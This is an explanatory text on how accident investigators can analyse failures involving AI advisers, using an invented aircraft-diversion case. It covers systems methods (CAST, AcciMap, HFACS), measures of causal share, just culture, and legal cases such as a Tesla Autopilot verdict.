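1. **Define the loss and the hazard.** Here the hazard is an aircraft approaching an airport where it can't land safely. Investigators set out the events and examine the equipment, including whether a windshear warning sounded and whether the crew could still have abandoned the landing.
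2. **Draw the control structure.** The regulator approves the adviser and oversees the airline. The developer supplies the adviser, and the airline trains the crew. The adviser makes recommendations to the crew, who fly the aircraft. Investigators also draw the feedback that should travel the other way, such as crews' reports of bad advice.
3. **Examine each controller.** They state its duty, its unsafe action and its picture of the situation. An action can be unsafe because it contributed to the hazard and still have been reasonable at the time.
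4. **Ask why.** They look for what made each action seem right, or what led the software to produce it.
5. **Look at the whole structure.** They check for missing feedback and conflicting assumptions, and then write recommendations.

The drawing should show how people actually work. One of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees said that pilots use appealing but uncertified systems as their main source of information, against their instructions. A diagram copied from the operating manual would not show that practice.

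The findings in this table are invented.

| Controller | Duty | Unsafe action | Picture of the situation | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew | Choose an airport where they can land safely | Turned towards A despite the radar return | Believed the adviser had the same radar data | The display and manual did not list its data sources |
| Adviser | Rank the airports within reach | Put A first without a warning | Held no data about the storm cell | The developer had not connected it to the radar |
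| Developer | Make the adviser safe to use with the data it receives | Released it without an alert for missing weather data | Expected crews to check their radar | Its test pilots had ten minutes to decide |
| Airline | Train crews to use the adviser and spot its errors | Used only correct recommendations in training | Believed that approval covered bad weather | The developer had not explained the limits |
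| Regulator | Check that the human role is realistic | Accepted the crew as the safeguard against bad advice | Expected training to cover the adviser's limits | Separate offices assessed the software and the training |

The table shows that the parties relied on one another. The developer relied on the crew to catch the error, while the crew relied on the adviser. The airline relied on the regulator's approval, and the regulator relied on the airline's training. An investigator who examined only the captain's choice would miss most of these dependencies.

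If the captain had flown to B instead, the last three rows would barely change. Investigators would add questions about the runway at B, such as whether the crew knew how much distance they needed to stop on a wet surface, but most of the recommendations would be the same. This helps in a double bind, because the airline can fix the shared causes without first deciding whether it wants captains to follow the adviser more often or less.

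### AcciMap and HFACS

AcciMap is a diagram that arranges the causes of an accident by level. It grew out of the work of the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. Government and regulators are at the top, companies and managers in the middle, and people's actions and physical events at the bottom. Arrows show how decisions on one level affected events on another.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a set of categories that originated in the US Navy. Analysts start with a person's unsafe act, then classify how the surrounding conditions, supervision and the organisation contributed to it. Because different analysts use the same categories, an airline can count causes across hundreds of incidents.

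For this purpose, CAST and AcciMap differ mainly in how they treat an AI that gave bad advice without breaking down. CAST treats the AI as a controller with its own responsibility and model of the situation, so investigators don't have to classify it as either an operator or a failed part. In an AcciMap, they can place the bad recommendation among the events at the bottom and the developer's decisions higher up. They don't have to decide what kind of thing the AI is, but they get less guidance on what to ask about it.

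HFACS fits least well because, in HFACS, only people can commit unsafe acts. The adviser would be classed as part of the technological environment that influenced the captain, and the analysis would still start from the captain's decision even if the adviser had made the more serious error. Kirwan thinks that HFACS will need new terms for interactions between people and AI, and that analysts must also consider how the AI can fail. An airline could add codes such as "followed wrong advice despite contrary evidence" and "rejected correct advice" for its own smaller investigations, while the authority used CAST for accidents.

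CAST is harder to apply to learned systems because investigators can ask the captain what they believed, but may have to infer how the adviser modelled the situation from its inputs and a replay. One expert told Hayes and Skogstad that it is almost impossible to trace an undesirable AI outcome back to what should change in the algorithm or its training. Investigators can still establish that the adviser had no radar data, even if they cannot explain how it weighed its other inputs.

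Published applications to AI accidents mostly concern cars. Appicharla notes in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (2026) that Read and colleagues used AcciMap in 2022 to study accidents involving automated vehicles. Appicharla combined two older methods to analyse the Tempe crash: the Swiss cheese model, in which accidents pass through holes in successive layers of defence, and MORT, a checklist of management failures. He went beyond the NTSB's findings about Uber's safety culture to ask how biases affect the design and approval of automated vehicles. For example, he argued that a British standard for vehicle trials neglects cognitive and systemic biases.

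This was a desk study of public information, and Appicharla acknowledges that such analyses depend on what the original investigators could obtain. The Tempe accident also doesn't show how well these methods would work on an accident like the diversion event, because the Tempe operator had no recommendation to consider.

### From findings to recommendations

Investigators need to send each recommendation to someone who can carry it out. Kirwan sorts safeguards for AI by their "risk owners" in four layers of an organisation:

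- Front-line and support staff keep an active role in safety and can use the AI as a second pair of eyes.
- The safety department learns from incidents and compares official procedures with what people actually do.
- Middle managers monitor the AI's performance and make sure that safety has priority when it trades one goal against another.
- Senior managers adopt a just culture policy that covers AI, and keep enough expertise in the organisation to understand what the AI can do.

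These layers are all within one organisation, so investigators must add layers for the developer and the regulator. They can also use Kirwan's 165 design requirements, which he wrote as questions for teams building AI assistants. The table paraphrases five of them to turn the invented findings into recommendations.

| Recipient | Recommendation after the diversion event | Kirwan's question |
|---|---|---|
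| Developer | Show which weather data the adviser used and flag anything missing | Do users know the AI's data sources? |
| Regulator | Test crews with wrong recommendations and only 90 seconds to decide | Does the information arrive in time for the person to weigh it? |
| Airline managers | Show crews when connecting flights affect the ranking | Can the person see the trade-offs that the AI makes? |
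| Training department | Include wrong recommendations in simulator sessions | Have users seen examples of incorrect advice in training? |
| Safety department | Review the logs and crews' reasons for overriding, and send the developer any faults | Are logs available for analysis after a failure? |

The HAIKU design teams usually took a day to go through the requirements. Their review of the assistant for startled pilots raised 27 issues for the designers to consider. The teams found the exercise useful, but their opinion does not show that it prevents accidents. Most prototypes were too early in development for the questions about training, which may be among the most important after an accident.

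Recommendations addressed to individual organisations can still leave gaps between them. The National Academies report *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) found that when a company relies on outside suppliers, a regulator cannot ensure safety by overseeing each organisation separately. It also found that the US Federal Aviation Administration generally had no comprehensive way to manage risks across the offices that certify technology, personnel and operators. Investigators of the diversion event could therefore recommend that one named official approve the adviser and its training together.

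Designers must also consider how much time a safeguard takes. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend adding friction to tools so that people reflect before accepting a machine's advice. A question such as "Have you checked the weather at A?" might help a doctor with ten minutes to spare, but could take up much of a crew's 90 seconds. An alert that appears only when weather data is missing would interrupt fewer crews.

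### If everyone contributed, who has to act?

Critics can object that systems methods spread causes so widely that nobody has to do anything. In the diversion event, the developer can blame the airline, the airline can blame the regulator, and the regulator can blame the crew. Appicharla cites safety researchers who object to focusing on higher-level causes and want investigators to balance them against front-line errors. He treats this objection as one of the hidden conditions that lead to accidents. This is a poor answer because a method is very hard to correct if its users count criticism of it as a cause of accidents.

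Investigators would do better to include a cause in the report only if they have evidence that changing it would have made this accident, or a similar one, less likely. For example, competition between airlines may have influenced the adviser's design, but unless the investigators can show how, they should leave it out. Each recommendation should name one recipient, one action and a way to check that the action worked. The investigators can later publish a list of the recommendations that nobody has carried out.

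When several organisations could fix the same problem, investigators should give the main task to the one that can fix it most reliably. The developer can build a missing-data alert once and install it on every aircraft, while the airline would have to train every captain to remember what the adviser can't see. The airline should still train its captains, but the developer should add the alert regardless.

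Investigators can also list the captain among the causes. If the captain ignored a clear warning that other pilots would have heeded, the report should describe this and recommend training or other action. The listed causes may not have contributed equally, and investigators who want to compare them need a separate method for estimating each one's share.

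## How to measure each party's causal share

Investigators of the hard landing at A may want to know how much the adviser and the crew each contributed to it. A causal share expresses each contribution as a number without implying fault. One measure applies to a single event, and another describes how a person and a machine behave over many decisions. The two can give opposite results for the same person, and neither is an established part of accident investigation.

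### Degree of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of causal share for single events in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), and explained it with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result by voting the other way. No single voter could have done so in an 11–0 win, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote caused the victory.

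Their solution is to count the fewest other things that would have to change before a factor made a difference. If that number is k, the factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1). In the 6–5 election, k is 0, so each supporter scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. Anything that was not a cause scores 0.

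Suppose the aircraft flew to A only because the adviser recommended it and the crew accepted. Either a different recommendation or a refusal would have prevented the accident, so k is 0 for both the adviser and the crew, and each scores 1.

Now suppose the crew had independently chosen A, so that the recommendation and the crew's own plan would each have led to the accident alone. If the developer had corrected only the recommendation, the aircraft would still have gone to A. Changing either one makes a difference only if the other changes too, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

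The scores need not add up to 1. They add up to 2 when both factors were necessary, and the scores of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election add up to 6. A score of 1 for the crew therefore does not lower the adviser's score. Chockler (2016) wrote in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. But readers may still treat the scores as shares of a fixed total, since participants in Meier and colleagues' study blamed one party less when they blamed the other more.

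### What the score depends on

The score of 1/2 holds only if both causes actually contributed. Chockler and Halpern imagine Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. In a model that records only who threw, each child scores 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy scores 0 and Suzy scores 1. Suzy's score falls to 1/2 if the analyst excludes the hypothetical case in which Billy throws alone and misses.

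The crew's plan raises the same problem. If the pilots had A in mind but turned there because of the recommendation, their plan was a backup that never took effect, and it may score 0. Investigators would need good evidence of timing to choose between the two models. They should also publish the factors they used and how they assumed those factors interact.

The measure also can't rank the causes that were necessary for the accident, because they all score 1. The windshear scores 1, and so does the airline's training if better training would have led the crew to refuse A.

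A score of 1 doesn't imply a mistake either. The Boeing crew at Überlingen reacted correctly, but their continued descent scores 1 because reversing it in time would have prevented the collision.

Chockler and Halpern handle knowledge separately, with a "degree of blame", which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the person considered possible beforehand, weighted by how likely each seemed. Suppose only one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds live bullets, and no marksman knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A captain who saw a 5% chance of an accident at A would have a degree of blame of 0.05 for flying there, even after the accident happened.

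The degree of blame can change if investigators base it on what the captain should have known, which lawyers may dispute. Safety investigators don't need this number, and the word "blame" would cause trouble in a no-blame report. They can instead compare the expected harms of following the AI and overriding it. This comparison already takes account of what the captain knew, and it includes the expected harm of the alternative, which Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out.

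### The person's share over many decisions

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, considered 1/(k+1) of limited use for designing systems because it looks back at one known set of actions. That objection matters less to investigators, who have to look back. Their own measure, ResQu, estimates the person's average contribution over many decisions:

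person's share = uncertainty about the action once the AI's output is known ÷ total uncertainty about the action

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures uncertainty, where p is the probability of each possible action. Two equally likely actions have an entropy of 1 bit, like a coin toss.

Suppose an adviser recommends continuing in half of cases and diverting in the rest. Crews depart from its advice 5% of the time, whichever it recommends. They therefore continue and divert equally often, so the total uncertainty about their choice is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.05 × log₂ 0.05) − (0.95 × log₂ 0.95), or about 0.29 bits, which makes the crews' share about 0.29.

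| How often crews depart from the advice | Crews' share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The human share is much larger than the percentage of departures, so "a human share of 29%" is easy to misread. The last row reflects the fact that crews who always did the opposite of what the adviser recommended would be as predictable from its output as crews who always obeyed.

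The result also depends on how an analyst codes the decisions. An airline might record only whether crews took the adviser's first choice or another airport. The coded advice would then always be "first choice", so knowing it would remove no uncertainty about the crew's decision. Even crews who took the first choice in 99% of cases would get a share of 1.

### What people did and what they felt

ResQu can give an optimal share, for someone who makes the best possible use of the AI, or a measured share, calculated from what people actually did. Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the two in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. Sixty students played factory inspectors. They judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a red or green light. The researchers varied how clearly the rectangles differed and whether the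 light was right 69% or 87% of the time.

| Student's own evidence | Light | Optimal share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

Students with weak evidence and the more accurate light took almost four times the optimal causal share. They were also worse than the light alone at telling good items from bad, so they would have done better to copy it. A high human share can therefore mean that people are interfering with good advice.

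Students' ratings of their own contribution followed what they did fairly closely. Those with weak evidence rated it at 2.5 out of 7 with the more accurate light and 4.3 with the less accurate one.

Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, then put 60 students in pairs, where one did the task and the other watched. Those doing the task all had weak evidence. They rated their own contribution at 2.5 with the more accurate light and 4.5 with the less accurate one, while the observers rated it at 3.1 and 4.2. The observers thus adjusted less for the light's accuracy, even though they had watched every decision. Investigators, who arrive after the event, could plausibly make the same error, but the participants in this study were engineering students doing a simple task with immediate feedback.

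### A tank of milk

The two measures can differ greatly, as they did at an Israeli cheese factory. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied an alert there that appears when a milk tank is empty, in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*. The operator responds by pressing a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and flushing the tank then ruins the milk.

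Operators can climb up and look inside the tank, but this takes 15 minutes, and the production delay costs about 750 shekels. Flushing a tank that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels. Even when an operator suspects that the alert is false, the tank is empty 99.8% of the time, so the expected cost is about 11 shekels for flushing and 748 for looking. The best policy is always to obey the alert, so the operator's optimal share is zero.

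The researchers asked five employees about a case in which an operator had acted on a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres. A control-room operator thought the action was mostly correct and that the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the two managers and a production worker largely agreed with the supervisor.

Five people are too few to support a general conclusion, but their reaction fits the results of the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), where participants assigned significant causality to a human who seemed to have even minimal control.

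The operator's degree of responsibility is 1, because the milk would have survived if nobody had pressed the button. Both results are correct, because pressing the button was necessary for this loss, but an operator who always obeys adds nothing to what the sensor has already determined.

The supervisor was also right that the operator could have called to ask about the tank, which the supervisor had filled half an hour earlier. The calculation omits this option. A call would cost far less than a 15-minute inspection. If it cost under 11 shekels, an operator who suspected a false alert should have made it, and the optimal share would no longer be zero.

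### Why a low share is ambiguous

A crew's low share can reflect good advice or the crew's passive acceptance of it. Imagine two airlines where the adviser again gives two recommendations equally often, and crews at each airline depart from its advice in 10 of 1,000 decisions. At one airline, the adviser is wrong 10 times and the crews catch every error. At the other, it is wrong 100 times, and the crews catch one error and reject nine good recommendations. The crews' share is 0.08 at both airlines.

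Investigators would learn more from counts of errors caught and good advice rejected. They should also check whose priorities the adviser follows. In Douer and Meyer's model, people should rely less on even a very capable machine if its designers weigh the outcomes differently from its users. When the evidence is weak and the aid is accurate, the optimal human share rises from 12% to 73% if the aid's threshold for raising an alarm is very different from the user's. If an adviser gives weight to passengers' connecting flights, a captain who cares only about a safe landing has reason to reject its advice more often.

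The share is also an average. In version two of the diversion event, the average of 0.08 does not describe the captain's override, because that override was one of the rare departures.

### Newer causal models

Researchers have recently tried to model the human and the AI together. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) describes an AI that decides when it is confident and passes other cases to a person. The paper first compares how often bad outcomes occur under this arrangement and when a human works alone. Investigators could usefully compare crews with and without the AI adviser in the same way.

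The proposed rules for a specific bad outcome are harder to accept. If a human alone would have avoided the outcome, the AI and whoever designed the mechanism for asking for help are responsible. If a human alone would have failed too, the human is responsible when the AI asked for help. Otherwise the AI and the designer are responsible, even though asking would have changed nothing.

The diversion adviser leaves every decision to the crew, so in effect it always asks. If the captain would have chosen A without the adviser, these rules make the captain responsible for an accident that a careful captain might have been unable to avoid. The researchers intend this, because they measure parties against standards they think responsible AI should meet. But the result combines cause with duty, and a safety investigation should keep the two separate.

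Another approach suits systems in which control passes back and forth between the human and the AI. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses the example of an AI and a clinician treating a patient with sepsis. It divides the effect of an early treatment choice into the part that works through the AI's and clinician's later decisions and the part that works through the patient's condition. An investigator would need a model of what each party would have done next. This is much easier to get for software, which can be replayed, than for a person.

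Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, simulated a person and an AI sharing a drive to work. They changed the person's decision about who should drive and reran the journey 300 times to estimate the chance of arriving on time. Investigators could simulate landings in the same way. Reporting that 20 of 1,000 simulated landings at B ended in an accident would be more informative than reporting a degree of responsibility, which treats the outcome of the alternative as certain.

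Fifty participants then judged pairs of failed journeys that differed only in whether the human's other choice would have worked. They held the human about 6.5 points more responsible, out of 100, when the other choice would have worked, though the margin of error just includes zero. Their judgments of the AI mostly followed how long it had driven. Participants varied widely, so an investigator can't expect readers to agree on what a causal share means.

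### When to report a number

The following rules are a proposal. For a single accident, investigators should usually state the finding in words, such as "either a different recommendation or a different crew response would have prevented the accident". A numerical degree of responsibility is useful when several causes were each sufficient for the accident and readers might think that removing one would have prevented it. Investigators should report the number only if a replay or other evidence supports each claim about what would have happened otherwise, and if the number stays the same under every reasonable choice of which factors to include. They should leave it out for the Katy crash, because nobody has yet published such evidence.

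The report should include a ResQu share only in its analysis of how crews use the adviser, never in a finding about one captain. Courts and employers could take a human share of 8% to mean 8% of the fault, but the calculation doesn't account for duties or intentions. The report should also give the optimal share, if engineers can estimate it, and explain how the decisions were coded.

Small samples are another reason to omit the figure. If crews departed from the advice in 10 of 200 decisions, the true rate could be from about 2.4% to 9%, and the share from 0.16 to 0.44. With 100 departures in 2,000 decisions, the share's range narrows to roughly 0.25 to 0.33. ResQu also assumes that the crews and the software behave consistently throughout the period, so engineers should not pool decisions from before and after a major update.

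## How investigators should assign responsibility

After investigators trace the causes of the hard landing at A, passengers' families, the airline and perhaps a prosecutor will want to know who was responsible. That question has at least four meanings. Safety investigators are well placed to say who caused the landing and whose job it was, but they should leave moral blame and legal liability to others.

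### Four meanings of responsibility

Devitt (2022), who studies responsibility in human-AI military teams, uses a list of five kinds of responsibility from a declaration on responsible AI. Four of them apply to a single accident. (The fifth concerns how trustworthy a person or organisation is in general.)

| Sense | Question | In version one of the diversion event |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What made the accident happen? | The adviser recommended A, the crew accepted, and the aircraft met windshear |
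| Task | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The crew had to choose a safe airport, and the airline had to train them to use the adviser |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | It depends on what each person knew and could have done |
| Legal | Who must pay or face punishment? | It depends on the country and the type of case |

The questions of who helped cause an accident, who was at fault and who is legally liable often have different answers. The Boeing crew at Überlingen helped cause the collision while doing what their job required. A manufacturer can be legally liable for a defect even if nobody there was careless.

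### What a safety report can state

Investigators already make causal findings. They can also report who had a particular task if a manual, contract or regulation assigned it. Sometimes the useful finding is that nobody had the task. In the diversion event, for example, perhaps no document made anyone responsible for telling crews which weather data the adviser lacked.

Moral and legal judgements need a different process from an accident investigation. Investigators take statements without the safeguards of a trial, such as the right to challenge other witnesses, and they tell people that the purpose is prevention. A captain who expected the investigator to pass judgement too would be wise to consult a lawyer before saying anything. The employer can decide whether the captain's conduct was acceptable, and a court can decide on liability. Nobody has the official job of deciding moral blame,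 and investigators should not take it on just because families want an answer.

A sceptic could say that task findings are blame in polite language. If a report states that the manual required the crew to compare the recommendation with the radar, and that they did not, many readers will take this as an accusation. Investigators can't prevent this entirely, but they can report in the same paragraph whether the crew had the time, information, authority and skill to make the comparison.

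The separation has limits. If investigators suspect unlawful interference, such as sabotage, EU law requires the investigator-in-charge to tell the competent authorities immediately.

### Whether to name people

EU law requires safety reports to protect the anonymity of the individuals involved. Signatories of aviation's Just Culture Manifesto similarly commit, for all incident reporting, to keep the identities of reporters and anyone else implicated confidential, unless those people agree to disclosure or the law requires it. The manifesto is reprinted in *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), issue 35 of EUROCONTROL's magazine *HindSight*.

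There is a reasonable case for naming the people involved in accident reports. After a major crash, journalists usually publish the captain's name within days, so leaving it out of the report may achieve little. Families may see the omission as a cover-up. Naming people also lets them answer criticism publicly.

The case against naming the person involved is stronger for a safety report. Other crews can learn everything they need from the person's role, training and view of the situation. Names add nothing to a recommendation and would discourage other pilots from reporting near misses.

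Anonymity protects people unequally in an AI accident. Anyone who knows the flight number can identify the captain, but few could identify the engineer who decided not to connect the AI adviser to the radar. A report that referred only to "the captain" and "the software" would also give the company that developed the software more privacy than the captain. Investigators should therefore name the organisations, the AI product and its version, and describe individuals by role.

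### Just culture in the two versions

The airline, as the captain's employer, has to apply the just culture standard to the facts that investigators establish, judging whether the captain's actions were in keeping with their training and experience. The table shows how it might do so.

| What the evidence shows | Captain who followed the adviser to A | Captain who overrode it and flew to B |
|---|---|---|
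| The airline never explained the adviser's limits | No discipline. The captain reasonably assumed that it had the radar data | No discipline. The captain reasonably trusted the radar |
| The captain knew which checks to make but ran out of time | No discipline | No discipline |
| The captain had time but forgot a check | Honest mistake, so retraining | Honest mistake, so retraining |
| The captain knowingly disregarded an unmistakable danger | Possible gross negligence, such as landing despite a clear windshear warning | Possible gross negligence, such as landing after calculating that the runway was too short |

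The earlier calculation favoured B in both versions, given the larger record of the adviser's performance, but that does not make the captain who flew to A negligent. A faint radar return is not an obvious risk, and a captain can choose the worse option while acting as the airline taught.

If the airline had ordered crews to always follow the adviser, the override might look like a wilful violation. But a captain who disobeys an order because they believe it endangers the passengers is different from one who ignores it for convenience, and pilots in command normally have authority to break rules in an emergency.

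Organisations differ on when individuals should be held accountable. In *HindSight*, the Romanian air traffic company ROMATSA wrote that individuals should be accountable if they "knowingly violate safety procedures or policies". The EU definition also excludes gross negligence, which may not involve a knowing breach. Baumgartner and Malakis point out that gross negligence is a regulatory term, not one from human factors research. Investigators can describe what a captain saw and did, but an airline can't determine from human factors research alone whether that was gross negligence.

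Tony Licu, who heads EUROCONTROL's safety unit, complains in the same issue that people sometimes overcomplicate just culture with flow diagrams and substitution tests. He prefers to call it being fair with people and doing the right thing. That is a good aim, but two managers who both want to be fair may still disagree about the override at B. A written test at least lets the captain see how the airline reached its decision.

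### Why training matters so much

If investigators judge captains by what their training covered, a poorly trained captain has a strong defence, and responsibility moves to the airline. Baumgartner and Malakis ask whether air traffic controllers should learn about problems such as overfitting (when a model fits its training data too closely to work well on new data) before they receive digital assistants.

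Pilots probably need training that is more practical than machine-learning theory. A captain could pass an exam on overfitting and still not know that the adviser lacks radar data. It is more useful for investigators to ask whether the training would have helped a typical captain recognise this error.

The training standard also gives airlines a way to shift blame. An airline could add 40 pages on the adviser's limitations to the manual, have every pilot sign for them, and later argue that the captain had been warned. Investigators should therefore find out what crews practised and remembered, as well as what they signed, because otherwise a longer manual would make the captain easier to punish without making anyone safer.

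### Negligence without a negligent machine

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, Kirwan observes that "gross negligence", "wilful violations" and "destructive acts" all imply intent and an understanding of right and wrong, and asks whether they could ever apply to an AI. Accident reports should not apply these terms to an AI. An airline can retrain or dismiss a captain, and a court can fine one, but these measures make no sense for an AI that advises on diversions, because it has no licence, wages or reputation to lose. Calling it negligent would also not explain why it made the recommendation or who could have prevented it.

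Even if an AI disregarded an explicit instruction, investigators would need to ask how the developer had tested it and why nobody noticed the problem earlier. They should replace the question "Was the AI negligent?" with findings about four kinds of organisation:

- those that designed it, including what they knew about its errors;
- those that certified it, including what evidence they accepted that crews could catch those errors;
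- those that bought it, including whether they asked how often it was wrong;
- those that deployed it, including how they trained crews and followed up complaints.

The facts about each organisation will usually fit one of four descriptions: nobody could reasonably have discovered the flaw beforehand, ordinary testing would have revealed it, the organisation knew and left it in place, or the organisation knew and hid it. Under this proposed scale, investigators would report the dates, tests and messages that show which description fits, and leave a regulator or court to decide the consequences.

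The people inside these organisations need protection too. The EU definition of just culture covers "front-line operators or other persons", which is broad enough to include an engineer. A programmer who reports having missed a fault should get the same treatment as a pilot who reports having missed a radar return. The company should not be able to use that protection to avoid answering for its decisions.

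### What aviation professionals think

In a survey that closed in January 2024, EASA asked 231 aviation professionals who should answer for an AI's failure. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) describes the survey's scenario, in which a digital controller detects conflicts between aircraft and resolves them automatically, while a human planner coordinates traffic into and out of the sector. The digital controller fails and two aircraft come too close, without further consequences. Respondents imagined being the planner and chose one party for each question.

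| Party | Should be held responsible | Should be held accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic service provider | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| Designer of the digital controller | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Approval or oversight authority | 15.6% | 27.3% |
| Manufacturer of the digital controller | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Human planner | 12.6% | 5.6% |

The service provider came first on both questions, but its lead on responsibility depends on EASA having listed the designer and manufacturer separately. Together they received 37.7%, more than the provider. EASA also didn't explain in the published questions how being accountable differs from being responsible, so it is hard to know why the authority's share rises so much in the second column.

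Few respondents chose the human. This seems to contradict Kirwan's expectation that people will blame the pilot, but the question stated that the AI had failed, and respondents were imagining themselves in the role they judged. After a real accident, the parties may spend months disputing whether the AI failed. Respondents agreed much more about the need for rules, and 227 of the 231 wanted regulation of accountability for highly automated systems. One worried that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine".

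### Does the nearest person absorb the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this worry the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology and its makers. She drew on cases including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

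The Tempe case fits well, since only the operator faced criminal charges. So do the experiments in which people held a bank employee more responsible when the employee's teammate was an AI. Other evidence doesn't fit. Most respondents in EASA's survey chose an organisation, and in 2025 a Florida jury found a driver mostly at fault for a crash but still ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

One explanation is that criminal and civil cases have different aims. Prosecutors need to show serious wrongdoing, and they need either a person to charge or an identifiable corporate offence. Injured people need someone who can pay them compensation. The same accident can therefore end with the operator convicted and the company paying. Elish's account seems most reliable for criminal cases and for early news coverage, before anyone has examined the machine.

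Kirwan warns that certification will turn suspicion towards the human. This is plausible, particularly inside an airline, where managers may treat approval as proof that the AI was not at fault. But over a quarter of EASA's respondents held the approving authority accountable, so a certificate can also draw attention to whoever issued it. And in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a US appeals court decided that federal approval of an aircraft engine's design did not in itself bar a claim that the design was defective.

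Researchers could test the warning by telling half of a group of mock jurors that a regulator had certified the adviser. Until they do, investigators should report what the certificate covered. If the regulator never tested the adviser with missing weather data, its approval is no evidence that the captain should have trusted the adviser in a storm.

### Can nobody be responsible?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the opposite problem in 2004. The developers of a learning machine may be unable to predict what it will do, and its users may be unable to control it. If blame requires knowledge and control, nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap.

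The gap is smaller than it appears. It mostly concerns moral responsibility, since investigators can still find causes, and a law can make a manufacturer pay without proof of fault. Developers also don't need to predict each output to be responsible. The adviser's developer could not have known that it would recommend A that night, but could have foreseen that a system without radar data would sometimes send a crew towards a storm.

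Some responsibility gaps will remain. Suppose the developer and regulator tested the adviser thoroughly, the airline trained its crews well, and a rare combination of inputs still produced a dangerous recommendation that no captain could have recognised. The report should then state that there is no evidence that anyone failed to do their job. Investigators may feel pressure to find a culprit, and the captain is the easiest one to find, so a responsibility gap can create a moral crumple zone.

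### People who cannot act well

Devitt offers a third account, based on military targeting. Armies often attribute civilian deaths to a few "bad apples" who kill deliberately or "mad apples" who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good people in situations where they can't exercise their own judgement properly. An AI that combines information and recommends targets can lead its operators to comply, especially when they lack the time or expertise to question it. Devitt expects society to punish these operators after an incident, while the people who built and deployed the system largely escape punishment.

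On Devitt's account, people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, could have intervened and were free to decide. Someone with poor information isn't blameworthy unless they kept themselves from getting better information. These conditions closely resemble the four tests of control, but those tests establish whether the person could have caught the error, not whether blame would be fair.

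The comparison with aviation is limited because soldiers work under orders and may be using force deliberately, whereas a captain has legal authority to refuse the adviser's recommendation and wants nobody hurt. Devitt's prediction about punishment also rests on argument rather than data. The most useful idea for investigators is that an organisation can create the conditions for a bad decision before anyone makes it. An airline that gives a crew 90 seconds to decide, an adviser with unknown data sources and no practice at spotting its errors has already created many of those conditions.

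The condition about information also counts against some operators. A captain who skipped the training, or switched off an alert because it was annoying, helped cause their own ignorance.

### Would sparing people make them careless?

Pilots who expect no consequences might check the adviser less often. There is some evidence that accountability helps. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. These students made fewer errors from relying on an automated aid than students who did not expect to justify themselves. In an earlier simulator study of professional pilots, telling pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference, but those who felt accountable, whether or not they had been told so, checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

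Accountability in these studies meant having to explain oneself afterwards, not prison or dismissal. An airline can preserve it by asking captains to discuss their decisions in routine debriefings, after both good and bad outcomes. Just culture also allows punishment for gross negligence, so captains still have a reason to take obvious risks seriously.

The other objection is that no-blame rules could shelter developers. A company might claim that a safety report cleared it of liability, when the investigators never considered liability. It might also claim that its internal documents are confidential because it gave them to the investigation. Authorities can address the first problem by stating in the report that it neither blames nor exonerates anyone. For the second, they should make clear that giving a document to investigators does not protect the company's own copy. Kirwan also argues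 against legal exemptions for AI developers, since these could shift the burden to users and communities with fewer resources.

### How a Florida jury divided liability

Civil courts have to express responsibility as a sum of money. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

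In August 2025, jurors assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, making Tesla's share roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

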